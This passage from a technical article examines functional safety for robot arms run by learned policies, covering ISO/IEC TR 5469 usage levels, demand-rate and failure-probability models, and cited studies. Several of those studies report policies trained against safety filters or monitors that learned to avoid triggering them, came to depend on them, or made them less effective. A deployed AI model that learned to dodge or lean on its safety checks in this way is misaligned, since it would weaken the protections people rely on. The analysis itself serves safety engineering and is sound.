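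The safety function would be necessary even if the policy had a proven record at that limit. The arm beside the walkway would still need a workspace limit with a PFD of about 0.05, which falls within SIL 1.

### How ISO/IEC classifies the policy

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example scheme for classifying AI by technology and by use. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than binding requirements.

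The technology class depends on how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III. The usage level describes how the AI relates to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Guidance for Class III | Learning during operation |
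|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions possible | No adequate method known | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics; no automated decisions | No adequate method known | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | No adequate method known | No |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system; no automated decisions | No adequate method known | No |
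| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | No adequate method known | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and behavior control | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Possible |

A learned policy behind a certified stop could be Level C or Level D. Level C fits the wording better, because ISO/IEC's example for that level is AI that raises or lowers "the demand rate placed on a safety system", and a policy that moves the arm towards people raises that rate.

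The case for Level D is that the safety function works the same way whether the policy is good or bad. ISO/IEC's example of adequate segregation is a sandbox or hypervisor, which separates programs on shared hardware. A safety controller with its own processors and sensors is more separate than those programs are. The stop also provides the "behaviour control" that Level D requires. If causing demands were enough to rule out Level D, no AI in direct control of a dangerous machine could qualify, however good its protection.

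The choice between Levels C and D matters most for a Class III policy. According to the report, there is no known adequate way to assure such a policy at Level C, even with a certified stop between it and the drives. At Level D, the engineer can apply existing risk-reduction concepts, and the policy may keep learning while the robot works.

The level should follow from the safety argument. For the arm beside the walkway, the required PFD depends on how often the policy errs, so the designer cannot also claim the policy has no effect on safety, and the arm belongs in at least Level C. A note to Level C mentions AI whose failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk", and a strict assessor could object that this policy's failures are critical. At the bench, an engineer who relies only on the PFH has a good case for Level D, provided the policy cannot change the safety limits and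 its stops do not wear out the hardware faster than the PFH assumes.

Taking credit for a low demand rate puts the policy in Level C, where the 2024 report gives no method for Class III. But IEC 61508-1 would allow operating data to support a modest claim, whatever the technology. The standard takes precedence over the report, which only gives guidance, but an assessor may still ask about the conflict.

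### The successor, TS 22440

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to succeed the report. It began with Part 1, on requirements, which was registered as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers Part 2, on guidance, and Part 3 will give examples of application. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

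The scope still includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and BSI describes it as unchanged from the original document. Designers who rely on Level C or D should check whether the final specification keeps the 2024 definitions.

The specification could matter more than the report. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 covers Class I software, and covers Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs it. If the final text keeps this scope, a designer could not use IEC 61508 to certify a Class III policy, and so could not claim a failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, even if the policy ran on a SIL-rated computer.

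### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system for feedback control. TR 5469 divides AI into a model, which holds knowledge about the application, and an algorithm, which uses the model and other inputs to produce something such as a prediction. Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network helps to fly an aircraft. The controller uses sensor measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings to produce actuator commands rather than predictions, and the aircraft's response changes the next measurements.

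Ladkin's more serious objection is that the report does not adequately address adaptive controllers that contain a neural network. According to the report, the algorithm itself plays no functional safety role, and engineers can often handle its integrity with existing standards. In adaptive control, however, the controller containing the network is one of the main influences on safety, since a wrong command can cause harm. The same applies to a robot policy that chooses where the arm goes next.

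A defender of the report could reply that a prediction is only one example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. On that reading, the policy's trained weights are the model, the software that runs them is the algorithm, and a motion command is the output. This answers the objection about outputs, but the weights still determine how the arm moves, so engineers need a way to assess the motion commands as well as the software.

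The criticism is weaker against Levels C and D, which depend on how the AI relates to the safety function, not on the AI's internal structure. Ladkin also places any safety function between the controller and the actuators, as a certified stop sits between the policy and the drives. But Ladkin would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating range, which is much stricter than a limit of three bad swings a year. Ladkin also calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial, so a designer with a well-documented count may still have to persuade the assessor to accept counting as evidence.

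## The view that demand rate and failure probability cannot be separated

Reliability researchers, several of them at City, University of London, argue that a monitor's chance of failing depends on which dangerous situations it has to handle, and that the controller it monitors helps determine those situations. A new policy can therefore change both the demand rate (d) and the probability of failure on demand (PFD), sometimes in opposite directions. Designers who count demands calculate d × PFD by measuring d and taking PFD from the safety function's data sheet. These researchers object that this treats PFD as a property of the function alone.

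### Why the mix of demands matters

Let dᵢ be the rate of demands of type i. Let pᵢ be the probability that the function fails to prevent harm in a demand of that type, either because its hardware has failed or because working hardware reacts too late. The hazard frequency is then

h = Σ dᵢpᵢ.

Dividing h by the total demand rate gives an average probability of failure. The policy influences the weights in that average, so the average can change while every pᵢ stays the same.

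Suppose a function that stops an arm when someone comes too close receives 100 demands. In 99, the person walks up in plain view of the scanner, and the function fails with probability 10⁻⁴ each time. In the other, the person leans in from behind a stack of crates, so the scanner detects them late and the probability of failure is 0.1. Engineers then retrain the policy to slow the arm when it sees someone approaching. This removes 90% of the common demands but none of the rare ones, because the policy's camera can't see behind the crates either.

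| | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common demands | 99 | 9.9 | −90% |
| Rare demands | 1 | 1 | none |
| All demands | 100 | 10.9 | −89% |
| Expected failures, common demands | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | −90% |
| Expected failures, rare demands | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| All expected failures | 0.110 | 0.101 | −8% |
| Average probability of failure | 0.0011 | 0.0093 | 8.4 times higher |

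An engineer who counted the demands and kept the old average failure probability would predict 0.012 failures, about an eighth of the true figure. The new policy is still slightly better than the old one, but the benefit would disappear if retraining also made the rare demands 9% more frequent.

A cautious engineer could use the worst pᵢ for every demand, which gives an upper limit on failures for any mix of demands. Here that limit is 10 failures for the old policy, about 90 times the true figure. The limit is therefore useful only if the function handles even its worst type of demand well.

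The theory behind this view comes from work on redundant software. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) considers a protection system with two differently designed channels, either of which can act alone. Littlewood and his colleagues call it completely unrealistic to assume that the channels fail independently, because some demands are harder than others for every designer. They also report that researchers have found no simple upper limit on the correlation between the channels' failures.

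In one of their examples, the channels fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 demands, so independence would give a joint failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A test of 10,000 demands produces ten failures of one channel, five of the other and no joint failures. An assessor who initially treated every joint probability up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ as equally likely would get a median estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the figure under independence. That initial assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so the gap reflects the limited evidence from 10,000 demands as well as any real correlation between the channels.

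Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extended the analysis to a main component and a checker, which is closer to a policy and its safety function. Let e be the probability that the policy makes a dangerous motion in a given situation, and g the probability that the function would stop it in time. Averaged over all situations, the probability that a dangerous motion gets through is

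mean(e) × (1 − mean(g)) − cov(e, g).

If the policy errs mostly where the function is weak, the covariance cov(e, g) is negative and the true figure is higher than the product. Suppose that low sun falls on a bench 10% of the time, and that the function stops every dangerous motion in normal light but only half of them in low sun. It would stop 95% of dangerous motions spread evenly over the day. If a policy makes one dangerous motion per 1,000 movements regardless of the light, the function misses 5 dangerous motions per 100,000 movements. If another policy has the same overall error rate but makes all its errors in low sun, the function misses 50.

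Since nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, the product could be too high or too low. Popov and Strigini go further and argue that a checker's success rate is undefined until someone specifies the component it checks. They add that a change to a component is certain to improve the whole system only if it corrects some errors and introduces no new ones. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this, because it can change the output in situations that the old version handled well.

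### A simulated car that became less safe

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove a car. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked obstacles with its own laser sensor and triggered emergency braking when one came too close for the car's speed.

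The team saved the network at five stages of training and drove each version through the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The network first drove alone until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash, to see whether the monitor would have prevented it.

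The share of crashes that the monitor prevented corresponds to 1 minus the average probability of failure. The table compares the second and fifth stages, the two best versions of the network.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Share prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
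| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later network crashed less often than the earlier one without the monitor, but more often with it. The later network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor used to catch, and the monitor missed a larger share of those that remained. Averaged over the four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

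Training still made the car safer overall, since the first version with the monitor crashed about 0.256 times per kilometre. The result comes from one network that was still crashing every few kilometres when training stopped. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The monitor also misses a quarter of all crashes, which makes it much weaker than a certified protective stop, so a shift in the mix can do more harm.

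The experiment shows that giving the monitor its own sensors is not enough to separate the demand rate from the failure probability. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. Industry pairs learned controllers with simple monitors largely to avoid this repeated testing.

### Training with a safety filter

Many researchers place a safety filter between a learned policy and the motors. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one, usually the closest it can find. A certified protective stop is cruder, but it also intervenes in the policy's behavior, and engineers can use both during training.

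Training on the interventions usually makes them rarer. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) retrained a neural controller each time a monitor handed control to a backup. Over 1,000 random starts, the controller met the handover condition 100 times at first and 8 times after about 71,000 updates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car's planner heavily early in training and much less later. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found the same pattern in software agents, where a gate that checks each action intervened in 39.2% of runs before training and 8.8% after.

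These figures don't transfer from one task to another. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports how often a shield changed a neural controller's actions in four benchmarks with different obstacles. The count for 200 runs ranged from 241 to 5,789, or about 1 to 29 per run.

A fall in the number of demands can also hide a change in the kinds of hazard the robot meets. A policy that loses reward at each intervention learns to avoid whatever triggers the filter, which may differ from what is dangerous. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a simulated car trained with a filter that was meant to stop it hitting obstacles. The filter almost eliminated those collisions, but it did not protect against curbs, and the car hit the curb more often than one trained without the filter, during both training and testing. Terrosi and colleagues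 ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would make the monitor even less effective, but leave this to future experiments.

A policy can also come to depend on the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and angle. The filter was active throughout training, and the policy lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction. They varied the weight of that penalty and tested each policy with and without the filter. The return measures how closely the drone followed its path, up to a maximum of 250.

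| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy flew well only while the filter corrected it. A larger penalty restored the return with the filter off, but every policy in the study still broke the limits without the filter, and none did while it was on.

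In the product d × PFD, the demand rate d should be the rate during the hours when the safety function has failed, but a log records the rate while the function works. For a policy trained without the function, the two rates should be similar. A policy trained with it may have learned to run the arm into the speed limit and rely on the safety function to brake. If the function then fails without anyone noticing, such a policy will not have learned to slow the arm itself. Engineers can check for this in simulation by switching the function off and counting the dangerous motions.

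Leaving the filter out of training also has a drawback, because a policy trained without it may trigger it often. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained one policy with a filter and added the same filter afterwards to four policies trained without it. When the two players had identical roles, adding the filter afterwards raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The filter intervened frequently because the policies kept proposing unsafe actions.

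In a version with an attacker and a defender, 87.9% of games were free of violations when the filter was used with the policy that had trained with it. With the other four policies, between 69.1% and 76.6% of games were. Wu and colleagues counted games, not interventions, so their results cannot be split into a demand rate and a failure probability. The results do show that a filter's success rate with one policy poorly predicts its success rate with another.

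An intervention may cause the next demand. When a robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into motion, a filter's correction can move it into a situation that its training demonstrations did not cover, where its next action is less predictable (*Intervention-Robust VLA*, 2026). *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar drift when a filter has to intervene constantly, and proposes training the policy on the corrected actions. Without such training, a policy's demands may arrive in bursts.

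*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports a more favorable view. In two simulated tasks, each repeated with five random seeds, one type of filter allowed no safety violations during training. The paper also argues that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the policy's final performance. Both results depend on a filter that always keeps the robot safe. They are a good reason to train with a filter, but they do not cover the hours when the filter has failed.

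### Shared sensors, power and computing

A single fault can both create a demand on a safety function and disable that function. Suppose the example arm's policy and its separation monitor used the same depth camera, and the image froze once in ten years without triggering an alarm. That is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ freezes per hour, about 38 times the arm's PFH. Even if someone was within reach only 5% of the time, the freezes would cause 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, nearly twice the PFH. Multiplying two small probabilities would miss these accidents, because the frequency of the shared fault adds directly to the hazard frequency.

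Certified figures can leave out such causes. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the standard's definition of PFD, which covers the function's unavailability "assuming that the required external resources are provided". Electrical power is one such resource. A complete power cut is usually harmless, because designers normally make the arm stop when the safety function loses power. A voltage dip that corrupts data without shutting anything down is harder to rule out.

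Running a learned policy and its safety monitor on the same computer creates a timing problem. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a neural controller and a safety monitor run in isolated virtual machines on one computer. The monitor switches to a simpler controller when the system becomes unstable, for example after a push. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest run of the switching logic took almost 28 times as long as the fastest. An engineer must show that even the slowest run meets the reaction time in the safety calculation, whatever load the policy puts on the processor.

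Some proposed monitors are designed to take the same inputs as the component they watch. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) is a learned model that uses those inputs to predict how risky the component's output is. It may catch errors that the component makes on a good image. But if dirt on the lens hides a person, neither the monitor nor the component has any information about that person.

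Channels can also share the processing of sensor data before it reaches them. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus aircraft use differently designed software channels for flight control, but an algorithm that removed false spikes from sensor data caused the accident, and it had no differently designed backup. On a robot, a shared program that filters depth images or converts coordinates could cause a similar failure.

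Separate sensors, power supplies and processors remove most of these causes, but both systems still operate in the same hall. Low sun or dust can degrade a camera and an optical scanner together, which produces the negative covariance in Popov and Strigini's formula. A monitor that measures something physically different from the policy's input, such as pressure on a floor mat, is less likely to be degraded by the same conditions.

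### People who bypass the function

The policy also affects the safety function by changing how staff behave. Staff who are tired of frequent stops can bridge a contact, loosen a limit, or restart the arm without checking why it stopped. On the example arm, 49 of every 50 stops are unnecessary.

Loosening a limit can make a safety function less protective in a way that no hardware test would reveal. The minimum separation for an arm moving at 1 metre per second was 1.1 metres before margins. If a technician reduces it to 0.8 metres so that the arm doesn't stop for people who are only passing, the scanner and relays will still work as designed, but a person who walks straight at the approaching arm can reach it before it stops. The probability of failure for that type of demand is then close to 1, although the PFH on the certificate has not changed.

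Germany has the best data on how often people defeat safeguards. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and analyzed about 200 machines on behalf of HVBG, then the federation of industrial accident insurers. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), they found that people had temporarily or permanently defeated around 37% of protective devices, on recent machines as well as old ones. The IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, says the study is still the only systematic investigation of the subject.

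The institute ran a shorter follow-up survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports the answers of 839 people, most of them occupational safety professionals. On average, they estimated that staff defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. In wood and metal processing, the estimated total was 39.6%. About a quarter of respondents knew of a resulting accident. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of such injuries in Germany at roughly 10,000 a year.

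The two surveys can't be compared to find a trend, because the first counted protective devices and the second counted machines. The newer figures are also estimates from people whom the institute recruited at trade fairs, in journals and on social media. Of these respondents, 57.3% thought that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

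How often staff defeat a safeguard varies with its type. Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, had the highest figure, with 45.4% of respondents saying that staff defeat them frequently or permanently. The figure for protective devices such as light barriers was 14.9%, and DGUV explains that people generally find these less of a hindrance. A separation monitor is a protective device, but it could lose that advantage if an unpredictable policy caused a stop every few minutes.

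Respondents most often said that staff defeat safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). A new policy will probably need a lot of troubleshooting, with technicians standing close to the arm to see why it drops parts. Where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere.

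Neither survey measured whether more frequent stops lead to more bypassing, so the size of this coupling for a learned policy is unknown. But bypassing the example function just 1% of the time would disable it for another 88 hours a year, compared with an average of 11.5 hours from hidden hardware failures at a PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻³.

The demand rate and the probability of failure can also fall together. A policy that keeps its distance from people causes fewer stops, which gives staff less reason to interfere with the safety function.

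### The reply that random hardware failures do not depend on the demand

Functional safety engineers have a strong reply. The PFD on a certificate describes random hardware failures, and these do not depend on why a demand arose. If a relay contact has welded shut, it will fail to cut the power whether a visitor or a policy caused the danger. Every type of demand then has the same probability of failure, u, and the sum reduces to the familiar product:

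h = Σ dᵢu = d × PFD.

Popov and Strigini accept a version of this argument for computer faults caused by cosmic radiation. Engineers can expose a computer to much stronger radiation than it would meet in service and measure what share of the resulting faults its checker catches. If the stronger radiation has the same composition and hits the same places, it changes the number of faults but not their mix, so the measured share should hold in normal use. This does not apply if the radiation is so strong that a second fault arrives before the system has dealt with the first.

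On a robot, the reply works best for a simple function that relies on the same few parts every time. A joint speed limit, for example, compares the measured speed with a fixed threshold and cuts the power if the speed is too high. The arm's task and the policy's goal make little difference to how this works.

The reply gets weaker as a function has more to interpret. Let sᵢ be the probability that a function in full working order still fails in a demand of type i. The total probability of failure for that type is

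pᵢ = u + (1 − u)sᵢ.

The function in the 100-demand example could instead have the example arm's hardware, with u = 1.3 × 10⁻³. If, apart from hardware failures, it succeeded in every common demand and failed in a tenth of the rare ones, retraining the policy would cut the expected failures by half, from 0.230 to 0.114. Without the rare type, they would fall by 90%, exactly in proportion to demands. The fixed PFD is therefore a good approximation if u is much larger than every sᵢ, but the certificate includes only u.

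*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains why. PFD is the average share of time during which a function is unable to respond. A software error triggered only by a particular input takes up none of that time, because the function is available until the demand arrives and then gives the wrong response. Such errors therefore add nothing to PFD, however often they occur. A function could have a very low PFD and still fail every time a person approached from a certain angle.

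IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, and some engineers conclude that probability has no place in analyzing them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects that conclusion. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but the input may arrive at random. On a robot, the policy helps determine how often that input arrives, so retraining the policy can make a previously hidden error cause failures every week.

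Hardware failures can also depend on the demand. A fault may disable only part of a function, such as one sector of a scanner's field of view, and its effect then depends on which side of the arm the policy works on. According to the standard's notes to the definition of PFD, the term also includes failures caused by demands, of which wear is the most familiar, and tests cannot detect these failures.

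Designers can strengthen the reply by keeping the safety function so simple that it might contain no design errors. Littlewood and Rushby analyze a system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. They based this on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and the backup was hard-wired. Assessors would estimate the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any error that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often B fails.

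If B is perfect, it never fails, whatever A does. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability that both fail in a demand is then at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

This product is valid even if the channels do not fail independently, because B's perfection is a fixed property that does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails in one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Assessors still have to estimate both numbers, and their doubts about one may be related to their doubts about the other. The limit also leaves out hardware failures, which an engineer would have to add.

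By the same reasoning, the hazard frequency from design errors under a learned policy is at most the demand rate times the probability that the safety function is imperfect. This limit applies to any mix of demands, so retraining cannot invalidate it unless the demand rate rises. But the example arm has about 700 demands a year, so a 1% chance of imperfection gives a limit of seven accidents a year, far too high to be useful. With one demand in ten years, the limit would be one accident in 1,000 years. The argument is also easier to make for a speed limit than for a separation monitor, which has to recognize people in dust, glare and clutter.

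## When demand rate times failure probability gives the hazard frequency

Even if a hidden hardware failure disables the safety function for every type of demand, the product d × PFD can be several hundred times too high. For the example arm, the product gives 0.92 dangerous events a year, although the safety function fails only 0.0026 times a year. The figure of 0.92 is right only if nobody reacts when the function fails to stop the arm.

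### Deriving the product

A single channel has failed by time *t* after a proof test with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The exact average over the test interval is

PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

For the example arm, λT is 0.0026, and the usual approximation λT/2 is less than 0.1% too high.

Now let demands arrive at random at rate *d*. In a short time Δt, a demand arrives with probability dΔt, and it finds the function failed with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Adding these contributions over the interval and dividing by T gives

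h = d × PFD ≈ dλT/2.

The derivation needs six assumptions besides a small λT:

- The failure rate λ stays constant, however old the function is and however often it operates. Parts that wear out with use do not behave this way.
- The proof test finds every hidden failure, and repair takes no time.
- Demands arrive independently of whether the function is working.
- Demands are spread evenly over the test interval.
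- Each demand is over in a moment.
- A failed function stays failed, and the robot keeps working, until the next proof test.

Some of these assumptions can be false without much effect on the example arm, but others matter a lot. If the yearly test misses 10% of hidden failures and nobody replaces the function for 20 years, the average PFD over that time is 2.9 times the formula's value. The last assumption, if false, causes a much larger error in the opposite direction.

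### Why the product can exceed the failure rate

The example function has a hidden failure about once in 380 years. On average, the failure occurs halfway between two yearly tests, so about 350 demands occur without protection in the six months before the next test. Multiplying demand rate by failure probability counts every one of these demands as a hazardous event, which gives 350 events in 380 years, or 0.92 a year. That rate therefore describes an arm that injures nobody for centuries and then injures someone about twice a day for six months.

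If the first unprotected demand reveals the failure, a factory would stop work until somebody had repaired the function. Each failure would then lead to at most one event, so the hazard frequency could not exceed the failure rate λ, which is 0.0026 a year. Machinery engineers reach the same limit, h ≤ PFH, by treating the policy as permanently failed.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows the same error with a process-industry safety function that fails once in 25 years and is proof tested yearly. At one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability gives one hazardous event in 500 years, which is sensible. At 100 demands a year, it gives two events a year, 50 times the function's failure rate.

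The product of demand rate and PFD is unsuitable when a safety function receives a demand every hour, yet a common argument against using PFD for machines relies on it. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* calculates that, at this demand rate, a SIL 1 function would let a hazardous event through roughly once a shift. But a single-channel function with a PFD of 0.1 and yearly tests has a dangerous failure only once in five years. An event every shift is possible only in the months after such a failure, and only if the machine keeps running. Analog Devices also notes that the hazardous event rate cannot exceed the rate of dangerous undetected failures, a limit that the once-a-shift figure far exceeds.

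The choice of formula can change the required SIL. King describes a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare, with 22 demands a year on its high-pressure safety function. The target is one explosion in a million years, and the safeguards and circumstances that apply after the function fails reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000. The function may therefore fail 0.05 times a year, so SIL 1 is enough. Multiplying demand rate by failure probability would instead require a PFD of 0.0023, which is SIL 2 and more expensive to install and maintain.

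The gap is wider for the similar drum that Lundteigen and colleagues analyze. At 20 demands a year, multiplying demand rate by failure probability leads to a SIL 3 requirement, while the same target expressed as a PFH is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 permits both measures in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

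In King's case, the lower SIL is easy to defend. If the function fails to relieve the pressure, a bursting disc or rupture pin should open and the operators will have to replace it, so the first unprotected demand leaves evidence. A robot arm that fails to stop and passes close to someone's head may leave no evidence.

### The formulas between the two limits

The product is accurate when demands are rare compared with tests, and λ is accurate when demands are very frequent and the first unprotected one ends the work. The Henley–Kumamoto equation covers the range between them. It appears in IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on the logic behind SIL targets, and Analog Devices gives it in this form:

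h = PFH × (1 − e^(−dT/2)).

King uses the same equation with λ in place of PFH and credits it to a book by Trevor Kletz on identifying and assessing industrial hazards.

If a function fails *s* hours after a test, T − *s* hours remain until the next test. The probability that at least one demand arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−d(T − *s*)). If we assume that every failure occurs halfway between tests, T − *s* is T/2, and multiplying the probability by the failure rate gives the equation.

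In reality, a failure is about equally likely at any point in the interval. Averaging the probability over all those points gives the exact result for a single channel with a small λT:

h = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)].

The key quantity in all three formulas is dT, the average number of demands between proof tests. The table gives the hazard frequency as a multiple of λ.

| dT | Demands if tests are yearly | Product, dλT/2 | Henley–Kumamoto | Exact |
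|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One in ten years | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 1 | One a year | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Two a year | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 700 | Two a day | 350 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The Henley–Kumamoto equation is always slightly too high, by at most about 15%, when dT is near 4.5. The chance of meeting a demand rises quickly in the first hours after a failure and then levels off, so early failures raise the average less than late ones lower it. Engineers seldom know λ to within 15%, so this simpler equation is good enough for most purposes. The product of demand rate and failure probability is 3% too high at dT = 0.1, 36% too high at dT = 1 and 350 times too high for the example arm.

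Since the error depends on dT, the limit of one demand a year is a poor guide to whether the product is valid. A function with one demand every two years is in low-demand mode, but if it is proof-tested only every ten years, dT is 5 and the product is three times too high. For the example arm, the product would be accurate if technicians tested the function every 75 minutes, because dT would then be 0.1.

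The product reaches λ at dT = 2, when demands come twice as often as tests. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 uses the same threshold as its second criterion for leaving low-demand mode. Its other criterion, a limit of one demand a year, fits the SIL table instead. Analog Devices notes that the PFD and PFH scales agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, slightly less than one a year. For example, the upper end of the SIL 2 band for PFD is 10⁻², and multiplying it by 10⁻⁴ demands per hour gives 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper end of the SIL 2 band for PFH.

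Sometimes a target can be met only by testing more often than demands arrive. The function on Lundteigen and colleagues' drum fails 0.036 times a year, but the target allows only 0.01 events a year, so the limit h ≤ λ is not enough to meet it. At 20 demands a year, meeting the target takes 36 proof tests a year according to the product, or 29 according to the exact formula. If the target were ten times stricter, the product would give 359 tests a year, which Lundteigen and colleagues consider unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the equipment.

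### What happens when the demand rate is underestimated

The exact formula also shows that underestimating *d* can raise the hazard frequency only to a limit. King's function, designed for one demand in ten years, has a hazard frequency of 0.002 events a year. If the true demand rate were far higher, that frequency could rise to at most 0.04 a year, the function's failure rate. In general, the hazard frequency can grow by a factor of at most about 2/(dT), where *d* is the low rate that the designer assumed.

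For process plants, exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* reports that a higher demand rate than the designer assumed can raise the hazardous event rate to almost ten times the tolerable limit, even though the safety function meets its own target. exida recommends that designers assume a demand rate no lower than operating data can confirm, such as one demand in ten years.

A policy update can therefore change the hazard frequency greatly on one robot and barely on another. The bench arm has 700 demands between tests, so its hazard frequency is within 0.2% of λ, and even a hundredfold rise in demands would make almost no difference. The arm beside the walkway places a true demand on its workspace limit about once in a hundred years. Its hazard frequency is only 0.005λ, and a bad update could multiply it by up to 200. Retraining is therefore more likely to invalidate a hazard estimate that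 relies on a low demand rate than one that assumes λ.

Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, keeps the product and changes the PFD instead. Hokstad calls the standard's distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary, and derives an average PFD that depends on the demand rate, on the assumption that each demand also serves as a functional test. For a single channel, dividing the exact result above by *d* gives such a PFD:

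PFD = (λ/d)[1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)].

On the example arm, the PFD is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.3 × 10⁻³ from λT/2. The function spends much less time in a failed state because the first unprotected demand arrives after about half a day and leads to a repair. The product h = d × PFD then gives the correct 0.0026 events a year. The multiplication therefore remains valid at high demand rates, but the approximation λT/2 does not.

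Hokstad argues that engineers should use this PFD, or the hazard rate, at both low and high demand rates, and that PFH is mainly relevant in continuous mode. This works well for calculating risk, but not for reading a SIL from the standard's table. A PFD of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ is below the SIL 4 band, although the hardware is the same SIL 2 channel. The PFD would also fall each time the policy became more dangerous, because more frequent demands would reveal failures sooner.

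### What the cap depends on

The limit h ≤ λ assumes that somebody notices the first unprotected demand, traces it to the safety function and stops work until the function is repaired. Let *q* be the probability that this happens after any one unprotected demand. Noticed demands then arrive at a rate of dq, and in the *u* hours left before the next test, the expected number of unprotected demands is (1 − e^(−dqu))/q. Averaging over all possible times of failure gives

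h = (λ/q)[1 − (1 − e^(−dqT))/(dqT)].

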